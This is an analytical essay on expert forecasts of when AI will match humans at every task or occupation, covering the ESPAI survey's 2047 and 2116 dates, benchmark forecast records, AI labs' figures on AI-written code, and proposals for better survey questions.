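How people judged the answers may also matter. The raters estimated that a tenth of the MIT assignments would take a person 25 hours or more, yet the models answered them in 700 words or fewer. A rater may accept a short answer that looks right but contains mistakes that someone would find after relying on it for a week. METR's automatic tests are stricter because they check whether the code runs.

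### Single tasks in the ESPAI

Forecasts for individual tasks can be checked long before a forecast for all tasks can. In the ESPAI, a task counts as feasible once a top lab could get a machine to do it within a year. The table compares forecasts for six of the survey's tasks with what has happened since. The 2016 dates come from the paper on the first round, and the 2023 column gives the range that contains each median date.

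| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | When AI could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | By about 2035 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | By about 2035 | 2022–23 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By about 2035 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2034–2047 | By November 2026 |
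| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | After 2047 | November 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | By 2033 | No clear date |

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement. OpenAI's Codex could write short programs from a description in 2021, and ChatGPT could write passable school essays by the end of 2022. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 list in later rounds, whether or not they thought machines could already do it. By October 2023, respondents were giving future dates for at least two tasks that AI could already do.

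The Putnam is an annual competition for undergraduates in North America, and its problems are so hard that the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best human score was 90. The model's result came 25 years earlier than researchers had predicted in 2016.

In 2023, the Millennium Prize task was the only one of the 39 tasks with a later median date than HLMI. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was proved in November 2026, in a proof produced with AI.

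That event closely fits the survey's description. The task was to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium problem, so one solution is enough. The institute's two-year wait before awarding a prize doesn't matter, because the question was about solving the problem. The only real objection concerns human help. If mathematicians supplied essential ideas, a strict judge could say that AI had not yet solved the problem by itself. Any journal would want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the judge could also object to counting it as a publishable theorem by AI. But the forecast was for after 2047, so it would be right only if AI still had not met the judge's standard two decades from now.

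Researchers in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded at the Putnam math competition, but it succeeded at the Putnam first. By 2025, several companies had shown robots folding clothes, though usually more slowly than a person.

The table probably makes researchers look more pessimistic than they were, because when a forecast date is still far off, the only error that can have shown up so far is the task arriving early. If robots don't learn to wire a house until 2070, for example, the error in the researchers' forecast won't show up for decades.

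Researchers have also changed their forecasts less for single tasks than for all tasks together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The date for HLMI, which covers every task, moved 13 years earlier. Changed forecasts for the listed tasks therefore don't explain most of the shift in the HLMI date.

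### Forecasts a year ahead

Forecasts for specific benchmarks over short periods are easier to score. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey released by the AI Digest. This is the survey Eli described, with a median HLMI date of 2030. As quoted by Epoch AI, the survey used AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers and apparently covers robotics. That is stricter than Eli's "every cognitive task".

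| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

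These forecasts were good. The median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on the other two. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected labs to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

The forecasters, most of whom came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, predicted AI revenue less accurately than test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Forecasters can evidently predict test scores well and still misjudge AI's use in the economy.

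The experts on the LEAP panel, who come from a wider range of fields, underestimated how fast AI would improve at coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted at the end of 2025 that the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

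That miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out under the article that the test set had only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% meant about two correct solutions and the result of 33% meant five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three. Still, the institute had found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

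AI has also nearly reached the panel's next coding forecast, months early. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

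Even people who track these measurements professionally have underestimated progress. Cotra, who now works at METR and placed third among 421 forecasters for 2025, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by December. By early March the estimate was already 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software felt "much too conservative".

### What early arrivals imply for "every task"

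HLMI arrives when machines can do the last task, so a single early arrival directly brings that date forward only if that task would have been the last. Suppose a forecaster expected machines to solve a Millennium problem in 2060 and to do everything else by 2045. After the Riemann proof, that forecaster should move their HLMI forecast to 2045. Someone who expected house wiring to come last, in 2060, can accept that they were badly wrong about mathematics and still forecast HLMI in 2060.

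As a group, the ESPAI's respondents gave an earlier date for HLMI than for the Millennium task. These dates contradict each other if "every task" includes solving such problems, because HLMI can't then come before the Millennium task. The proof removes this contradiction, but it gives no direct reason to move the HLMI forecast earlier than 2047.

There could be an indirect reason, since researchers who were wrong about mathematics may have been wrong about the speed of AI in general. But a general error can't fully explain how wrong they were about mathematics. In 2023 they put the Millennium task at least 24 years away, and it took three. If they had overestimated every wait by the same factor of eight, HLMI would also have arrived in 2026. It hasn't, since models can't design an evaluation that METR would use and robots still struggle with shirts.

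Computers can often check the results of the tasks that AI could do early, for example by verifying a proof or running a program, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers millions of times. This works much less well when success takes months to confirm or people disagree about what it is, as with choosing a research direction. It is also harder in the physical world, where every attempt takes time and can break something. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence about other work that a machine can check, but not about the rest.

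Progress on verifiable tasks could still speed up progress on other tasks by accelerating AI research, much of which is programming. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 well ahead of another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. If later models can, AI may learn to do the remaining tasks much sooner than their current difficulty suggests. That possibility is a better reason to expect HLMI before 2047 than AI's success at solving mathematics problems.

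The record of task forecasts provides the least evidence about work that nobody has defined. All 39 of the ESPAI's tasks have a recognisable result, such as a proof, a folded shirt or a song. None is like noticing that a project has the wrong goal, so even perfect forecasts of when AI would do all 39 would give forecasters no track record on that part of people's jobs.

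## What would show that a whole occupation can be automated?

The strongest evidence would be a test in which a machine did everything a worker does for months, with no more help than the worker gets and at a lower cost, and satisfied judges with no stake in the result. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of the four occupations in the ESPAI. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, which now report how much of their own work AI does, and from two projects that grade AI on work people are normally paid to do.

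### The four test occupations

Respondents to the AI Impacts (2022) form estimate when four "present-day occupations" will be fully automatable, so their forecasts concern each job as it existed when they answered. If a truck driver's job in 2040 is to supervise convoys from an office, a machine that can do only that new job doesn't count.

| Occupation | Median date, 2016 survey | Chance by 2072, 2022 survey | Median date, 2023 survey |
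|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 90% | About 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 80% | Between 2031 and 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | About 50% | After 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Not given | After surgeon, before 2116 |

For 2016, Grace and colleagues gave single years for three of the jobs and broke down the AI researcher forecast by where respondents had studied. The 2022 column comes from *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), a summary by the research firm HolonIQ. It says the surgeon figure means half of surgical roles being automated, but the survey asked for the chance that machines could do the whole job. The 2023 dates are approximate because they are based on each job's rank among the other milestones in Grace and colleagues' results. Truck driver, for example, ranks between two tasks that each have a wait of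 12 years.

All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only the date for AI researcher was earlier in 2023 than in 2016. The 2016 respondents expected to wait 11 years for a machine that could do a truck driver's job, and the 2023 respondents expected to wait about 12.

The date forecast in 2016 for truck drivers is now a year away and looks too early. Aurora, an American self-driving company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although it said the truck didn't need one.

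Even a truck with no one in the cab wouldn't show that a machine can do a driver's whole job unaided. Aurora designed its service to run between terminals, where people load, inspect and couple the trailers, and duties like these make up most of O*NET's list for drivers. The service might still cost less than employing a driver, even with the terminal workers included.

Surgery is further from full automation. In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders with nobody guiding its instruments. This was only one phase of an operation, performed on organs outside a body. A surgeon also decides whether to operate and handles bleeding during surgery.

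It is unclear what machines would have to do to automate the job of a retail salesperson. Online shops sell goods without salespeople, so one could argue that machines could already do this job years ago. Respondents evidently didn't read the question that way, since they gave dates in the 2030s. If the job has to be done in a physical shop, a machine must fetch shoes in another size, notice thieves and refold clothes that customers have left in a heap, and robots are still slow at folding.

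### AI research as the main case

AI researcher is the most informative of the four occupations, even though respondents expected it to be automated last. The companies with the strongest models employ AI researchers, can give them new tools first, and have started counting the results. One workplace can therefore provide measures of both individual tasks and the whole job.

The 2023 survey also covered several milestones on the way to automating this job. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune an existing language model by 2028, replicate a published machine-learning study by 2035, and run a new study and write it up by 2042. They expected the whole job to be automatable more than a decade after that.

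Many researchers think the last part will go faster. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One company scientist said that a model "really good at coding is almost already very good at ML R&D".

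Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and far from random. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. But the scientist's claim is specific, and it can be checked against figures the companies have since published on coding and research.

### What the company figures count

Three percentages from autumn 2026 seem to contradict one another:

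| Figure | What it counts | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90%, Anthropic, September | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Directed and reviewed |
| 26%, Anthropic, August | Research and development work that Claude led | Supervised |
| About 88%, Google DeepMind, October | Code changes that needed a person | Steered or contributed |

The 90% figure comes from a securities filing, which Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic published the 26% figure in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Decrypt reports the Google DeepMind figure in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

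Anthropic's 90% figure measures who produced the code, regardless of who decided that it should exist. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so the human contribution mattered.

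Code output is a poor guide to how much research gets done. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Anthropic's August risk report did not estimate that AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

That gives a rough limit on how much of the work AI had taken over. If AI removes a share *p* of the time a project takes and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes

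1 / (1 − *p*)

times as fast. A speed-up below 2 means that *p* is below one half. METR's later finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic would put *p* at about one half. The formula is crude, partly because some of the remaining time is spent waiting for computers to finish experiments. Still, it suggests that writing nearly all the code removes at most about half of the time that research takes.

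The 26% figure is closer to a measure of the job because it covers all of research and development and credits Claude only for work it led. The figure was below 1% in February. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work (the share it led divided by the share it didn't) therefore grew at least 35-fold in six months. If the odds keep growing at that rate for another six months, Claude's share will be above 90% by February 2027.

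I would not expect the trend to hold that neatly, because the work that Claude already leads is probably the easiest to hand over.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work. If those ratings overstate Claude's role, the true share is lower.

Google DeepMind's 88% is based on a much stricter test, because a single useful instruction from a person is enough to count a code change toward it. A company could report both kinds of figure about the same 100 changes. If AI wrote 90 of them and people steered or contributed to 88, then people steered or contributed to at least 78 of the changes AI wrote.

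The remaining 12% is the closest of these figures to a measure of unaided work, but it has no human baseline. Human engineers also get instructions from managers and corrections from colleagues, so the share of changes that a junior engineer at Google makes without direction or help might be low too.

None of the three percentages separately measures the decision about what to try next, which is much of what a senior researcher does. Anthropic has tested this directly, at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is real progress, but it is much slower than the rise in the share of work that Claude led.

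The company scientist was partly right. AI's skill at coding has made it very useful for research, but at Anthropic the share of code Claude wrote was more than three times the share of research and development it led.

### Tests on paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects, including architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. These projects are usually larger than the tasks in an ordinary benchmark. Human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional produced for the same project. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

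The best AI agent had a rate of 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The testers also improved the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate is probably higher now.

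These scores are far below those on GDPval, another test that compares AI with professionals, where the best models win or tie most of their comparisons. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so the size of the projects can't explain the whole difference. It may explain part of it, because a client who needs a finished animation can't use one that is mostly right.

An average of 15.8% is also weak evidence about any single occupation. Suppose the index had equal numbers of projects from seven kinds of work. AI could score about 14% by completing every project of one kind and none of the others, or one in seven projects of every kind. An occupation might be close to automatable in the first case, but none would be in the second. Scores for each kind of work would be more useful than the overall average.

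Even a perfect score would not show that AI can do a freelancer's whole job, because someone has already found the client, agreed on the project's scope and written the brief.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI's tests more closely resemble the work of one real employer. They grew out of an experiment by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he proposed repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, starting with his own. AI failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

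*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to other work at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI holds them to the standard it expects of people. In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met about 65% of the requirements on average.

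In November Hong reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so that index would not have predicted the 17-point difference.

None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, even though the average score was 82%. A report with sound data and clear charts, for example, can still be unusable if it misses the main finding. The average therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of an employee's job.

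The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgment. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's 26%. That bias may not affect the 26%, however, because judging who led a piece of work is different from judging its quality.

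A lower standard gives a different answer, since two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data center. The FAOL definition doesn't settle which of the two standards is the right comparison.

### Why employment data can't settle it

A job that machines can do should eventually lose its workers, but recent employment figures are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause.

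Even if AI caused the whole Stanford gap, that would not show that machines can do any of those jobs. Suppose AI lets each of ten junior programmers do 25% more work. Eight can now do what ten did before, so if the firm has no use for extra software, employment falls by 20%, but the firm still needs all eight.

The age pattern fits this kind of partial automation better than full automation. If machines could do the entire occupation, experienced workers should be at risk too. The pattern isn't decisive, because firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so full automation could also affect young people first.

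It is just as easy to make the opposite error and underestimate what can be automated. Aurora's truck had a person in the driver's seat whom the company considered unnecessary, so a count of jobs would have shown no change.

Forecasters expect employment to respond slowly. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that US employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One forecaster there expects slow adoption and the technology's limits to delay the effects on jobs. The 4% figure therefore doesn't indicate how many jobs machines will be able to do by 2035.

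Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, machines could become able to do an occupation without any visible break in the employment figures. Those figures matter a great deal for policy, but they are likely to be late evidence that an occupation can be automated.

### What a convincing test would need

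A convincing test would put a machine in a real job and keep it there. If the job were AI researcher, the machine would get a budget, a share of the computing power and a broad aim, and it would decide what to study.

A fairer definition of "unaided" would allow the machine the same supervision as a person in the same post, because no human researcher works without input from other people. The testers would have to log every instruction, correction and rescue for both the machine and the person. Google DeepMind's figure would be much more informative with such a comparison.

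The machine would also have to handle whatever work arrives, because testers who choose tasks in advance tend to leave out rare emergencies and unwritten duties. Replacing one researcher would not be enough either, since some researchers have much harder jobs than others. Field and colleagues cite a definition that addresses this by requiring AI to be able to substitute for *any* remote research worker at a leading AI company. In their own interviews, they used a looser definition that required only a meaningful contribution to developing frontier models, and Claude clearly meets that one already.

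Cost has to include failed attempts and the time people spend finding them. Suppose a client spends 10% of a freelancer's fee on checking each piece of AI work. With a success rate of 15.8%, the client would check about six attempts for every good one, and the checking alone would cost 63% of the fee. (This assumes that every attempt has the same chance. In practice AI would do some projects reliably and others never.)

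The test should last long enough for mistakes to appear. A bad research direction, for example, may look promising for a year. In trucking, the worst mistakes are rare, so the test has to cover a lot of driving. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was no higher.

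Choosing the judges may be the hardest part. AI companies have a financial interest in impressive results, and employees may be reluctant to find that a machine can replace them. Independent evaluators could compare the work without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it, but they would need access to the best models.

AI research could become automatable inside a company well before anyone outside could confirm it. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. One reason for keeping them internal was that computing power might be worth more replacing expensive researchers than serving customers.

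## Which forecast should be reported, and how could the question be asked better?

Anyone who cites the 2023 ESPAI should give both dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, and briefly explain what each means. Most people who cite it give only the first. A redesigned survey could show how much of the gap between the dates comes from wording, which would make it easier to choose which date to report.

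### What people cite

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI; six gave only the task date and one gave both. The sample is small and covers only 2024, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If authors who gave a single date had been equally likely to pick either, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance that all six picked tasks.

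The trade press has done the same. PYMNTS titled its article on the journal version of the survey paper *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, although the paper's abstract includes both dates.

One reason to prefer the HLMI date of 2047 is that it falls within the range of other forecasts based on judgment. Grace and colleagues list such forecasts with medians from 2031 to 2060, all earlier than the FAOL date of 2116. This is weak support, because those forecasters used other definitions and probably read one another's work. The paper also lists forecasts from formal models, which range from 2052 to after 3000, so 2116 is not an outlier among them.

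Giving both dates doesn't prevent misreadings. Sarma and colleagues give both, and they treat definitions more carefully than most. They list eight competing definitions, take AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work, and say they will note when a forecast uses a different definition. They still misdescribe both ESPAI milestones, and in particular they describe FAOL as depending on economic deployment.

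These mistakes make the gap look natural, since we would expect deployment to come well after capability. Respondents were told in both questions to ignore adoption, so none of them estimated the delay between the two. A government planner could still conclude that researchers expect about 70 years between machines being able to do all work and actually doing it, and that this leaves a comfortable amount of time to prepare.

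Language models drafted most of that review. The human authors say they corrected drafts that "conflated distinct concepts", but they may have missed this case.

### Reporting both dates

Grace and colleagues report the two results separately and discuss the difference in its own section. AI Impacts says it asks similar questions in several ways to find out whether seemingly unimportant choices change the answers, and that it highlights cases where they do.

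The best argument for reporting the two results separately is that nobody knows whether the two questions describe the same event, and separate reporting doesn't require an answer. Readers can take the two dates as forecasts of different things if they think an occupation involves more than its tasks. Otherwise, they can see that at least one set of answers must be wrong.

Adamczewski objects on practical grounds that one headline number will spread whatever the authors do, and that offering two makes it easier for people to choose the one that suits their preconceptions. His citation count supports the first claim. It supports the second less clearly, because varied preconceptions should have led at least some authors to choose 2116. But three of the six papers that gave only the task date are about catastrophic or existential risk from AI, so their authors may have had similar preconceptions.

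He also points out that the survey handles differing answers inconsistently. It keeps answers about tasks and occupations separate, yet it combines the answers of people who named years with those of people who gave probabilities, although these also differ a great deal. If differing answers had to stay separate, the survey would need four headline dates.

Averaging is a reasonable way to handle a difference between forecasts that name a year and forecasts that give a probability, because both are about the same milestone and the difference has to be a measurement problem. It may be less reasonable for forecasts about tasks and occupations, where the difference might reflect what people really believe about two separate milestones.

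### Pooling them into one estimate

Adamczewski instead combined the two groups. More than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations, so merging the answers directly would have given tasks 69% of the weight. He therefore resampled the occupation answers, drawing from them repeatedly until the two groups counted equally. This counts each occupation answer about 2.2 times on average but adds no new information.

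He then took the median probability in the combined set for each year. This median reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

He would rather people quote the range from 2048 to 2103 than the single year 2073, and he also wants them to see how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

The pooled estimate has the advantages of using the occupation answers that most people ignore and needing less extrapolation than the 2116 estimate. Half of the occupation group gave probabilities for years chosen by AI Impacts, and the last of those years happens to be 2073.

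The range is fragile, though, because it depends on taking the middle probability instead of the average. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the average chance in 2110 is 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. Giving the two equal weight produces

(80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%,

so an average-based estimate would reach 80% some time after 2110, not in 2103. It would also reach 20% before 2047, since by then the task answers alone contribute 25 points. Adamczewski is open about this. He rates his confidence that the middle value is an improvement on the average as "very low", and his confidence in pooling tasks with occupations as "moderate".

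The meaning of the pooled date, 2073, depends on whether both groups were forecasting the same event. If they were, the wording caused error, and averaging makes sense, at least if the two wordings mislead people by similar amounts in opposite directions. Nobody has shown that they do. If the groups were forecasting different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Similarly, if half of a bridge's engineers estimated when the structure would be finished and the other half estimated when traffic could cross, the average would not be an estimate of either date.

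The pooled estimate can always be read as a description of what researchers say when they are asked one of the two questions at random. Read this way, it depends on which questions the survey includes. If AI Impacts added a third question about 90% of tasks and pooled those answers too, the date would probably move earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

Adamczewski replies that science constantly aggregates things that are partly alike and partly different. That is true, and 2073 is a fair summary of the survey's answers, but it is hard to say what would have to happen in 2073 for the forecast to be right.

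The survey's organisers have only partly adopted his work. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* calls his report "illuminating", and he writes that they plan to use his code for future rounds. The journal version of their paper, published the following year, still gives two dates.

### Choosing the milestone that matters

People usually cite the survey because they want to know when AGI will arrive, and the definition of HLMI sounds more like AGI than the definition of FAOL does. But if respondents read "task" narrowly, their HLMI forecasts were for machines that can follow any clear instruction and perhaps still can't do an AI researcher's job. FAOL explicitly includes that job, and many people who worry about AGI worry about it in particular because machines that could do it could speed up their own development.

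By this argument, 2116 is the relevant date. Because the survey was not designed to measure dates after 2100, a fair summary might be that the typical researcher thinks AGI is very far off and may never come.

This is a good case for FAOL as a definition, but a much weaker one for 2116 as a date, because the occupation forecast is unstable and largely extrapolated. FAOL is also stricter than most people's idea of AGI, since few people would deny that AGI had arrived if machines could do every job except three.

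For some purposes, neither milestone helps. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results argues that AI could kill everyone before anyone had observed HLMI or FAOL, so the dates are little help in judging that danger. Sarma and colleagues make the milder point that AI could become dangerous in areas such as hacking or biology before it counts as AGI under any definition. They also describe 2024 policy exercises in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

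The right question therefore depends on what someone wants to know:

| What someone wants to know | Closest ESPAI question | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| When could machines do any clearly specified piece of work? | HLMI | Some respondents may have read "task" more broadly |
| When could AI do AI research by itself? | The occupation "AI researcher" | Respondents are judging their own job |
| When could machines do nearly all work? | None | Both general milestones require all of it |
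| When would no job technically need a person? | FAOL | The date is largely extrapolated |
| When could AI become dangerous? | None | The answer depends on particular capabilities |

Another reason to give both dates is that someone writing for a general audience can't know which of these a reader has in mind. It may also help to add probabilities for a single year. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance by 2043 was 35% for every task and 12% for every occupation. These figures need no fitted curve, and they show that the groups disagree about the next two decades as well as the next century. However, they come only from the answer format that produces later forecasts.

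### Asking a better question

The most useful experiment would separate the word "occupation" from the request to name one of the last jobs to be automated, since the ESPAI always uses the two together. It would fill in the missing combinations:

| | Nobody names a hard case first | Everyone names a hard case first |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Current HLMI question | New question |
| Every occupation | New question | Current FAOL question |

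If thinking of a hard case causes the delay, the dates in the right-hand column should be late for both tasks and occupations. If the word "occupation" causes it, the dates in the bottom row should be late whether or not people name a hard case. The four example occupations would have to come after these questions, because they could otherwise influence the answers in the bottom row. With as many respondents as in 2023, each of the four versions would get about 620 answers, three times as many as the FAOL question got in 2022.

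A natural second experiment would swap the examples. Half of the occupation group could start with jobs such as cashier and telemarketer instead of surgeon and AI researcher, and half of the task group could start with the hardest tasks on the list.

AI Impacts could also ask the same person both questions, in random order. The first answers would show whether the usual gap had appeared, and the second would show whether it persisted once people had seen both definitions. The second answers might understate the gap, though, because people like to appear consistent. The survey could then ask anyone who put occupations much later what machines would still be unable to do after mastering every task. Even a few hundred one-sentence replies would be more informative than the current guesses about what respondents meant.

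Defining "task" would help too. The survey could say that a task is any work someone might pay for, from filling in a form to running a company for a year. Under that definition, HLMI clearly includes every occupation. Some people will skim any definition, so AI Impacts should test its effect by giving it to only half of the task group and comparing the two halves' forecasts. If the half given the definition predicted HLMI decades later, that would be strong evidence that people normally read "task" narrowly.

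A fixed threshold would make the target less extreme. Asking about 50%, 90% and 100% of work together would show how much of the wait comes from the last few percent. Work would need a defined unit, and hours worked in a particular year, such as 2025, would be a sensible choice. Using hours avoids arguments about where one task ends and another begins, and fixing the year prevents new kinds of work from changing the target.

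Asking about physical work separately is less likely to explain the gap, since respondents didn't generally put manual jobs last, but it would still make the forecasts more useful. AI that could do every desk job but no plumbing would transform the economy without meeting the definition of HLMI or FAOL. Eli's survey and LEAP already exclude physical work, but neither also collects a date that includes it, so nobody can tell how much the exclusion changes the same forecasters' dates.

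The survey should also let people say that a milestone will never arrive. A Swedish questionnaire in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) first asks whether AI will ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and asks for a date only if the answer is yes. But someone who thinks the chance is 60% has to answer as though it were certain, and the last date option, "more than 20 years", would cover both of the ESPAI's waits of 24 and 93 years. A survey could avoid both problems by asking for the probability that the milestone ever happens, and then for dates assuming that it does.

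Changing the wording in any of these ways makes it harder to compare answers with those from earlier rounds. AI Impacts could keep the answers comparable by giving the old questions to part of the sample every time.

### Letting a panel decide

Someone has to judge whether a milestone has been reached, and no single measurement will settle that for "every occupation". For AGI, LEAP uses a majority vote of its panelists, which lets the Forecasting Research Institute score forecasts of something vague. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will vote as well as how AI will progress.

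An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people confuse the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario with the probability of that scenario. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. For rapid progress, the average expert answered 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

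Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that she will win.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Let *p* be someone's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it even if progress had not. The expected share is

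*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With percentages from one of titotal's examples (*p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%), the expected share is 36%, so a person who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 36%. A person with the same view of the panel who answers 23% must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Nobody can apply this correction to the real answers, because LEAP didn't ask for *a* or *b*, and some panelists seem to have misread the question. One superforecaster said he had misread it. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

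By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question. They wanted forecasts they could score, and they thought asking about the panel could separate a stubborn person's own view from the likely view of their peers. They also said the problem didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

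titotal's remedy is to ask for the person's own probability first, and then ask a separate question about the panel that the institute can score. This would work for AGI as well. Panelists could give one date for when machines will meet the definition and another for when most of the panel will agree that they have.

A vote also relies on panelists reading the definition the same way. Bouchard thought LEAP's *slow* scenario described something close to AGI. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some people thought AI had already reached it. Murphy also called the view that tasks and occupations are equivalent "reasonably disputed". A panel that disagreed this much could argue for years about whether machines could do every occupation.

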